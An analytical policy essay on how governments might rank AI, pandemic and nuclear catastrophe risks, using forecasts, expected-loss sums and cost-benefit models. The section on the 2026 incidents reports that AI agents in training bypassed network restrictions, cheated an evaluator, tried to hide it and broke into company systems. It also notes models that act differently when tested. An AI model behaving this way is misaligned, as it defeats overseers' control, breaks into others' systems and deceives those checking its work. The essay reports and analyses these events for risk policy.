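By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes on the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, and experts 24.6 per cent.

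Over all 38 questions in the check, including some on nuclear arsenals and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both greatly overestimated how fast clean hydrogen and carbon capture would advance. People who did well on short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend, although the group median was clearly more accurate than a typical member.

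The errors do matter for the part of the AI estimate that concerns how soon very capable systems will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly cheap AI systems that could replace human labour entirely, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. (The starting figures differ from those above because only some participants answered.) The superforecasters' original estimate was therefore low largely because they doubted that AGI would arrive soon enough. An official who shares their view of the danger, but now considers AGI before 2070 close to certain, should use a figure nearer to 1 per cent than to 0.2.

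The check cannot show whether the remaining judgement, about what AGI would do, was too high or too low. A forecaster who misjudged how an AI would do in a mathematics contest can still be right that people would keep control of the AI that won.

### Newer panels ask narrower questions

The Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to study one route to disaster, a human-caused epidemic. According to the institute's summary, most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. The figure rose to 1.5 per cent if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, gained certain abilities,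 such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

This estimate is more useful to a ministry because it specifies an event, its size and a trigger, and officials can check whether the trigger has occurred. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* goes further, basing its estimate on a model that combines past cases with expert judgement. If AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps significantly with planning an attack, the estimated yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The report's reviewers reached similar medians, though all were very uncertain.

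Both studies concern misuse rather than loss of control. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction still vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance by 2100 at 0.1 per cent and a worried group put it at 25 per cent. The worried group argued that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. No forecast due to be settled in the next few years would force either group to give up its view.

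Scaled to five years, the forecast of the tournament's AI experts would fall just above the British register's lowest likelihood band and far below the higher estimates in the five-year survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Much of that difference arises because the survey asked about serious AI harms, which are far more likely than the 800 million deaths the tournament asked about.

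### The reports and the incidents of 2026

Officials who make the case for AI risk now tend to cite scientific assessments and real events instead of forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest of these assessments. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full control of the content. As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* summarises it, loss of control could happen if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, and experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. The report thus supports planning for loss of control but doesn't estimate its likelihood.

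The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The statement is important but doesn't establish how likely that harm is. Science can't guarantee that there will be no nuclear war either, and the lack of a guarantee is consistent with a risk of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

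The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had more evidence to draw on for its second publication, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from September 2026. The brief examines the break-in at Hugging Face and the events that led up to it. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. They also cheated an evaluator, attempted to cover up the cheating, and broke into some of the computer systems at both companies. The agents chose each step themselves, without instructions from a person. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* adds that the agents were probably not acting out of malice, since they were taking part in a test of hacking skill.

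In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio says researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a system with a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to act on that goal, and surroundings that give it the chance. All three were present in a real system in the summer of 2026.

That is evidence that such behaviour also appears outside artificial laboratory puzzles. It also supports Carlsmith's third step, because a leading developer with strong commercial reasons to build obedient systems had trained agents that knowingly broke safety instructions. It gives much less support to the fourth step, because the damage was far below a trillion dollars, and it provides almost no evidence about how an escape would kill large numbers of people. The companies stopped the agents, and the brief warns only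 that this does not guarantee they could stop more capable ones.

The panel offers two interpretations. One is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which better engineering can fix. The other, more serious, is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to conceal what they do. The second should raise an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, while the first would leave it roughly unchanged. The brief doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety.

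AI now has close calls, as nuclear weapons do, and they are similarly hard to turn into a probability of catastrophe. Britain's AI Security Institute has added nineteen unsanctioned actions from its own tests to the record. Turning such counts into a rate requires knowing how many runs passed without trouble, and the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Even with a rate, analysts would still have to guess how likely an incident is to escalate.

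An invented example shows how far an incident should move an estimate. Suppose an official had put the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, and thinks an incident like the one in the summer of 2026 is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The official's estimate should rise to about 3 per cent. A colleague who started at 0.1 per cent and agrees about the factor of three should end up near 0.3 per cent, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of ten.

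### Whether such probabilities are any use to a government

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, and Sayash Kapoor think governments should stop using these probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted model. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because they have seen thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

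Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record does not justify trusting an unexplained estimate of a rare risk. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better under a common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. Nobody could therefore detect exaggeration of rare risks from a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such exaggeration is also common, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting.

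Their last argument is about legitimacy. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a median expert estimate of 3 per cent is not an explanation. They want governments to forecast nearer and clearer outcomes, such as AI's effect on jobs, and to choose policies that help even if the extinction risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they believe would probably increase the risk.

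The usual reply is that inaction also assumes a probability. If a measure would be worth its cost at a risk of 1 per cent, a government that rejects it as too costly is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it never states a number. A reader commenting on the essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

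The objection is a good reason not to treat the estimates as precise. The tournament gives no grounds for preferring 2.13 per cent to 1 or 4, and the wording experiment suggests that even the order of magnitude may depend on how the question is phrased. The objection is a weaker reason to assume that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who has to choose between forecasting specialists and AI experts should trust the specialists. But on the AI questions that the institute has since checked, both groups underestimated progress, and the specialists did so by more. Because those questions were about progress, the result doesn't refute the claim about rare disasters, but it removes one reason for preferring the lower estimate. The argument from missing precedents would also apply to a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, and few people think governments should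 ignore that risk until they have a theory of it.

The reply shows that a decision implies some probability, or at least an upper limit, but it doesn't settle whose probability to use. Taken alone, it would also support precautions against an alien invasion, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use, since doing nothing about aliens assumes a probability too. AI differs from aliens because there is evidence of the risk, including the incidents of 2026, and defenders of the numbers still have to present that evidence. A government can also gain time with inexpensive measures that provide more information, such as compulsory incident reports.

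Both sides tend to overlook that the tournament asked for the overall chance of each disaster, so participants had to guess what governments would do about it. Some argued that regulation would succeed or that people would not trust AI with critical systems. An official who uses the resulting low figure as a reason not to regulate may be relying on forecasts that assumed regulation.

Lohn offers a practical way between the two positions. In his example, you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But the three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the true probability could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the upper figure plausibility, which is what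 remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome, and the gap between the two figures is ignorance.

The same method works for AI forecasts. Each expert's view is split into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to one. The probability of catastrophe is then the evidence for it divided by the sum of the evidence for and against. Sceptics who put the probability at 0.1 per cent might assign 0.0005 to evidence for, 0.4995 to evidence against and 0.5 to ignorance. Worried experts who put it at 25 per cent might assign 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. In that case, the two groups see equally little evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it.

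Lohn doesn't know whether the real groups think this way, because nobody asked them. He also concedes that the mathematics for combining several experts' views can give strange results, and that his terms are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. His advice is useful despite those doubts because it takes so little effort to follow. When an adviser gives a probability, he suggests asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. An official should treat "2 per cent, and we know almost nothing" differently from "2 per cent, and we have studied this for decades".

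### The ranges side by side

| Risk | Event | Range | Source and date | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | More than 10% of people die | 2.13–12% | Hadshar; superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | To 2100 |
| AI | Extinction | 0.1–25% | Lohn, 2026, citing an earlier study of sceptical and worried groups | To 2100 |
| Nuclear war | More than 10% of people die | 4–8% | Forecasting Research Institute; superforecasters and nuclear experts, 2022 | To 2100 |
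| Pandemic, mostly natural | More than 1% of people die | 0.1–0.5% | Williams and the institute; historical rates used by forecasters, 2022 | Each year |
| Pandemic, human-caused | 100,000 people die | 0.3–1.5% | *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk*; expert panel, 2025; the higher figure assumes more capable AI | Each year |

The ranges in the table can't be used to rank the risks directly, because they cover different periods and different kinds of events. The pandemic figures look small because they are yearly, and 0.3 per cent a year comes to about 21 per cent by 2100. The AI and nuclear catastrophes in the table would also kill thousands of times as many people as the epidemic in the last row.

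Converting every forecast to a yearly rate works only for risks that stay steady. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent. Spread evenly, that gives about 0.4 per cent by the end of 2030, close to the 0.5 per cent they forecast. The same calculation for AI gives about 0.2 per cent, more than twenty times the 0.01 per cent they forecast, because they expected nearly all of the danger to come later. An official who needs a five-year figure for AI therefore has to ask experts for one rather than divide a forecast for the century.

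## Turning likelihood and harm into a rank

Once an official has a probability for each danger, the simplest way to rank them is by expected loss:

expected loss = probability × harm

The 2026 edition of the UK Government's register, for example, gives its pandemic scenario a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening within five years. The 2023 edition put the toll at up to 840,000 deaths, and the government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of its new pandemic strategy, still uses that figure. At that toll, the expected loss is between 42,000 deaths (5 per cent of 840,000) and 210,000 (25 per cent).

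An AI disaster that killed all 69 million people in the UK would do about 82 times as much harm as the pandemic. Its expected loss would equal the pandemic's at a probability of about 0.06 per cent (42,000 ÷ 69 million) to 0.3 per cent (210,000 ÷ 69 million). On this measure, an official who thinks such a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening within five years would rank it above the pandemic, while one who puts the chance at 0.01 per cent would rank it below.

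The 2022 forecasting tournament also allows a rough comparison with nuclear war. Its participants estimated the chance of an event by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The table assumes that Britain would lose exactly a tenth of its people.

| Danger | Probability | UK deaths | Expected UK deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% over five years | 840,000 | 42,000–210,000 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5–1% by 2030 | 6.9 million | 34,500–69,000 |
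| AI | 0.01–0.35% by 2030 | 6.9 million | 690–24,150 |

AI ranks last here, but the order could easily change. A tenth is the minimum for both nuclear war and AI, and the participants badly underestimated AI progress. If AI helped someone engineer an epidemic, the deaths might also be counted in the pandemic row.

The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that the pandemic scenario used in the table assumes no changes in behaviour and no successful government measures. The tournament's participants allowed for what governments would do about AI and nuclear weapons, so the table takes government action into account for those two risks but not for pandemics. Covid-19 killed over 200,000 people in the UK, even with lockdowns and vaccines. If the next pandemic also killed 200,000, the expected loss would fall to between 10,000 and 50,000 deaths, and the AI disaster that kills everyone would match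 it at a probability of 0.014 to 0.07 per cent.

Even the pandemic's probability is open to dispute. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reports that the UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25 per cent, higher than the register's band. The agency may have had a milder pandemic in mind.

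Multiplying likelihood by harm also involves some value judgements. It uses one scenario for each danger, whereas a full calculation would add up probability times harm for every level of severity. It counts each death equally, whether people die one at a time or all at once. It leaves out injuries, deaths abroad, the end of the country and everyone who would have been born later. A minister could reasonably accept these choices when assessing flood defences but not when assessing the risk of extinction.

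### Features that a single number hides

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American research organisation, decided against ranking dangers this way. They wrote the study because a 2022 law required the US government to assess six dangers: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. They had little confidence in any probability for the newest or least understood of these. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, for instance, range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They also thought the six arise from such different processes that a common number would hide more than it revealed.

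Instead they asked the same questions about each danger: what causes it, what harm it could do, how it may change over the next decade and what could reduce it. They counted four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. Including the last kind matters particularly for AI, because systems that took over people's decisions might kill few people.

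This approach identifies features that could move a danger up or down a ranking, but it doesn't produce the ranking itself, which is frustrating for an official with one budget. The table draws partly on the study.

| Feature | AI | Pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Ranges from failures of essential systems to human disempowerment; can worsen the other two dangers | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, and possibly billions of indirect ones |
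| Reversibility | Unknown, and none if people lose control permanently | Good so far: Britain has come through six major pandemics since 1900 | Uncertain, and none if ecological damage causes extinction |
| Warning time | Could be years of growing dependence or a few days | Usually weeks or months between the first cases and the peak | Minutes after a launch, though a political crisis may come first |
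| Who controls the cause | Mostly private companies, and the governments that can regulate them | Nobody, for natural outbreaks; laboratories and attackers for the rest | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Benefits forgone by restraint | Possibly very large | Small | Deterrence, for states that rely on it |
| Treaties and defences | Testing and some national rules, but no comparable treaty | Surveillance, vaccines, stockpiles and the WHO Pandemic Agreement | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, deterrence and what remains of arms control |

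Reversibility is a good reason to rank a danger higher than its expected deaths suggest. A government can prepare better for the next pandemic after one that kills 840,000 people, but nobody can recover from extinction. This applies equally to a nuclear war that ends in extinction, so reversibility separates extreme disasters from moderate ones more than it separates AI from other dangers. Willis and colleagues are highly confident only that people recover from ordinary disasters and never from extinction. They have low confidence in what anyone knows about the steps in between, such as whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction.

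The dangers also differ in what a government can do once a disaster has begun. For pandemics, the RAND study lists faster development of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, and better communication. For nuclear war, it lists stocks of food and medicine and plans to keep government running. For AI, it calls response and recovery "not applicable" because how a disaster might unfold is so uncertain. That goes too far for an AI escape that people could contain, because clean backups and a legal power to disconnect data centres would help. It is probably right for the extreme case, so most of the money for AI risk has to go on prevention.

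Restraint could mean giving up far more with AI than with the other dangers. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for AI that raised growth to 10 per cent a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his answer: explosive growth is worth the risk only if people expect AI to lengthen their lives a great deal, or if each doubling of income improves their lives by almost the same amount, however rich they already are. Otherwise, extra wealth soon matters much less than staying alive to enjoy it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes his surprise that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

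That model offers only a choice between risky AI and no AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, which extends the model for non-economists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and the possibility of growth without advanced AI. It finds that these additions weaken the case for accepting high risks. In any case, the benefits of AI affect how strictly governments should restrain it. A duty to report serious incidents preserves almost all of those benefits, so a government can rank the danger high without giving up the technology.

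How many people a government has to persuade depends partly on who controls the cause of the risk. In slides for a talk on the same paper, Jones attributes the world's success in managing nuclear weapons to their rarity. Few organisations can build a frontier model today, but many more can run a powerful one once a company publishes its parameters.

Existing protection also matters, because the first useful measure against a danger usually reduces it more than the hundredth does. The Cabinet Office cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty among Britain's protections against nuclear miscalculation. That protection is getting weaker. Tim Street, writing for the Nuclear Education Trust in November 2025, noted that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had ended in 2019, that New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in 2026, and that all nine nuclear states were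 modernising their weapons. An official who ranked nuclear war low ten years ago because treaties were containing it should reassess that ranking.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

People often compare AI to nuclear weapons, so an official might give both the same rank without considering these features. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works give similar reasons for the comparison. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, could shift the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. These are good reasons for a head of government to deal with AI personally and not leave it to an industry ministry.

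AI lacks most of the features that make nuclear weapons manageable. A warhead is a specific weapon that contains detectable material, whereas AI is general-purpose software. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and private companies lead its development, while states controlled nuclear technology from early on. After Hiroshima, governments had a common understanding of the nuclear danger, but they have no such agreement about AI.

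The closest match is between uranium and advanced computer chips. Both are physical, and only a few suppliers make the chips, so governments could try to control them. But chips are harder to find because they aren't radioactive. And once somebody releases a trained model, others can copy it without repeating the training, and such copying has no nuclear equivalent.

Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that it can be useful without being close. Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, to argue that states might not try to dominate others with superintelligence if rivals could sabotage their computing centres. Other writers draw lessons from failed attempts at nuclear control, such as the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after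 the Second World War. The plan would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb.

Nuclear history is more relevant to when officials should act, and doesn't help them estimate how likely an AI disaster is or how many people it would kill. Between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously considered plans for international control that would normally have looked naive, and then the Cold War ended the discussion. If AI is at a similar stage, waiting could do more harm than this year's probability of disaster suggests. But this is only one case, and Hatz warns that the parts of nuclear history that are most relevant may change faster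 than researchers can study them.

### What one country can change

Ranking dangers by size doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good, because a government can reduce some dangers more than others. Suppose a Canadian programme lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone in Canada by one in a million. Canada has about 41.5 million people, so the programme saves about 42 expected lives. To compare that benefit with the programme's cost, officials use the value of a statistical life, the amount a government treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death. At an illustrative C$8 million per life, the programme is worth about C$330 million.

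| Reduction in risk | Expected Canadian lives saved | Value at C$8 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | C$3.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 42 | C$330 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,150 | C$33 billion |

A cut of one in a million is worth the same whether the total risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, but the total affects how believable the cut is. Canada would have to remove only a ten-thousandth of a 1 per cent risk, but a hundredth of a 0.01 per cent risk, which is a lot to expect of a country with no frontier developer.

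A programme that costs C$100 million breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.3 in a million. Nobody has measured whether a testing institute or a diplomatic campaign can do that. This uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty about the value of a statistical life, which officials can look up.

Pandemics are different because a country can protect its own people even when it has no influence over where an outbreak begins. If better preparation cut deaths in the British scenario by a tenth, it would save an expected 4,200 to 21,000 lives. Britain would save as many if it lowered the probability of an AI disaster that kills everyone in the country by roughly 60 to 300 in a million. Preparing for a pandemic mostly takes British hospitals, laboratories and warehouses, while preventing an AI disaster depends heavily on decisions in Washington, Beijing and a few companies. An official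 who thinks AI is the greater danger could therefore still be right to spend more on pandemics.

These sums leave out foreigners, which matters when the disaster is global. Lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a million would save over 8,000 expected lives worldwide, only about one in 200 of them Canadian. Each state also gains from what the others spend, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

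### Two cases for spending much more

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending, even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Their calculation has four steps:

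1. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent chance of at least one.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it comes to about 1.85 per cent per decade.
3. Five billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American has about a 1.03 per cent chance of dying this way in the next decade.
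4. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the average down to about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Without AI, the 17 per cent total falls to about 8 per cent, so a reader who rejects Ord's estimate for AI should still accept about half of the argument. The nuclear part assumes that every full-scale war would kill 5 billion people. Shulman expects less starvation than the research they cite, though still billions of deaths. They also acknowledge that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones. They reply that their conclusion often requires only that the risk exceed some low level, and that the United States can buy useful protection now, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories.

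Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid a more ambitious argument made by some longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. These longtermists say that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots", since a government that followed it would impose extreme costs on people alive today in return for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They expect a policy that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one would. Measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, would then depend on how much voters were willing to pay out of concern for later generations.

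Jones treats AI separately and asks what share of GDP a society should spend on making it safer. If *s* is that share, his rule is:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

American agencies value a life at about US$10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones takes an extinction risk of 1 per cent and assumes that spending 1 per cent more lowers this risk by 0.01 per cent of its level. Multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 gives 0.018, which means spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

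Jones's fuller model gives larger numbers. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The model again gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is only 0.5 per cent. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averaged above 8 per cent of GDP, and in most cases it was worth spending at least 1 per cent.

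For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity during Covid-19, against a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount, and he told Stanford's business school that he doesn't claim to know the exact figure for AI (Gilson 2026).

In some of Jones's cases the right amount to spend is zero, because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. If his other baseline values stay the same, his equation gives zero whenever the risk is below about 0.24 per cent. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 per cent, which is above that threshold, while the superforecasters put it far below, at 0.01 per cent. Both figures are for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, so their estimates for extinction would be lower. The forecasters therefore disagree enough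 to change his model's recommendation from a huge programme to none.

The model also treats all spenders as a single decision-maker, which makes it a poor guide for a middle power acting alone. If a country accounts for one-fiftieth of the economy that could pay for AI safety, each per cent of GDP it spends buys one-fiftieth of the protection, and the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile for its own citizens rises from 0.24 to about 12 per cent. So Jones makes a strong case for a large joint effort, but he doesn't show that Canada should spend 1 per cent of its GDP by itself. A smaller country needs measures that are unusually cheap for what they achieve, or that change what larger countries do.

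*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate even a risk of about 1 per cent. Nobody can provide complete safety, so this figure is an upper limit for a budget and is little help in judging whether any particular programme is worth its price.

### Rules that give a different order

Expected loss is one way to rank dangers, but officials often follow other rules without naming them. The table shows how a middle power without nuclear weapons, such as Canada, might rank the three dangers under each rule.

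| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected loss in the next few years | Pandemic | Nuclear war | AI |
| Worst case first | AI | Nuclear war or engineered pandemic | The other of these |
| Most urgent first: earliest harm | Pandemic | Nuclear war | AI |
| Most urgent first: earliest loss of the chance to act | AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Neglected and tractable first | AI or pandemic | The other of these | Nuclear war |
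| Known threats first | Pandemic | Nuclear war | AI |

Ranking risks by their worst case moves AI up the list. Both groups in the tournament thought AI was the most likely of the three risks to cause human extinction, though they disagreed about which came second. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* describes a study that also puts AI first, above pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar storms, but notes that AI's dangers are the hardest of the four to predict.

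The ethical argument for this rule is that extinction would also prevent all future human lives. Willis and colleagues counter with the political scientist Joseph Nye's complaint that it creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". People may also have special duties to those they live among, particularly the vulnerable. The rule is also hard to apply, because if severity alone decides the order, any far-fetched extinction scenario outranks every ordinary danger. To be usable, it needs a minimum probability, such as the 1 in 100,000 a year in Britain's older guide to risk assessment. AI's place at the top then depends on whether its probability meets that minimum.

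Officials who rank dangers by urgency may put first either the harm likely to come soonest or the one they will soonest lose the chance to prevent. A pandemic leads under the first meaning, since both British estimates give a substantial chance of one within five years. Under the second, there is a good case for putting AI first, because governments can still influence how companies build systems that don't yet exist. Some critics of extinction warnings would apply the first meaning more strictly and also put AI first, but because of harms it already causes, such as loss of privacy and unfair treatment, rather than any risk of extinction.

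Donors often prefer problems that are neglected, meaning few others work on them, and tractable, meaning more effort would make a real difference. When GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, looked at global catastrophic risks, it asked who else was working on them and acknowledged that it didn't have a strong understanding of how more money would reduce the risk. Pandemics are less neglected because they already have agencies, budgets and stockpiles, but a health ministry knows roughly what its next purchase will do. AI is more neglected, but it is less clear what further spending would achieve. A country without nuclear weapons has little influence over the world's nine nuclear arsenals, so nuclear war ranks last for Canada but might not for Britain, which has one of them.

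Ranking known threats first is the most natural rule for a civil servant, who may have to defend the spending to auditors. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, and found that the direct effects of nuclear weapons are well understood. They found little evidence of any kind about AI. The incidents of 2026 have since moved AI up under this rule, but it still ranks below the other two.

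This rule keeps a government from chasing speculation, but it puts every new danger at the bottom of the ranking until it has done some damage, which may be too late if the damage can't be reversed. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and publicly funded research where it isn't. So even an official who ranks AI third on these grounds has a reason to fund research into it.

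## Testing the case for putting AI first

Showing that AI deserves a high priority is not enough to show that it deserves the highest. On 2 February 2026, Krueger, who had initiated the 2023 extinction statement, argued before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that AI should come first. *Evidence, Number 025* (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2026) lists two other witnesses for that hour, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark. Both belong to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Nobody on the panel opposed Krueger.

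The closest to an opposing witness was Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, who appeared three days later. The same committee's *Evidence, Number 026* (2026) records him saying that there was "not necessarily a lot of consensus" about superintelligence. He said that Rich Sutton, who runs Alberta's AI institute, saw the matter somewhat differently from Hinton and Bengio. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, replied that the experts agreed they were playing Russian roulette and disagreed only about the number of bullets. When Thériault asked whether Canada should back a pause, Solomon didn't answer the question and instead mentioned the C$50 million that the government had put into its AI safety institute.

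### Krueger's argument

Krueger's five-minute statement comes down to this:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system or how to show that it is safe, and more money is unlikely to change that soon.
3. If governments do nothing, superintelligence is about five years away.
4. Preventing it requires international action, which takes time, so governments can't wait for more evidence.
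5. Prevention is possible because very few companies make the necessary computer chips.
6. Every nation should therefore make slowing or pausing AI its first foreign policy priority.

The companies' ambition is the easiest part to check, because several of them announce it. Aguirre told the committee that more than one company openly says it is building AI that improves itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than US$53 billion of investment.

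Krueger's claim about safety combines a fact with a forecast. The fact is that developers don't fully understand the systems they train, so tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The incidents of summer 2026 fit that description. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a finding that also fits it, which is that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. The forecast is that no amount of investment will solve these problems in the foreseeable future. Krueger's only evidence for it was that thousands of research papers hadn't solved them yet. The forecast matters because if research could solve them in ten years, a government might do better to fund it than to campaign for a halt.

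A lack of proven safety methods also doesn't mean that disaster will follow. Krueger said only that a small error in a system's goals *might* lead it to take resources that people need to survive. But he also described a bad outcome that involves no technical failure. Even if the companies kept control of AI, he expected it to replace people throughout society and to take over political decisions because it would make them too quickly for people to take part.

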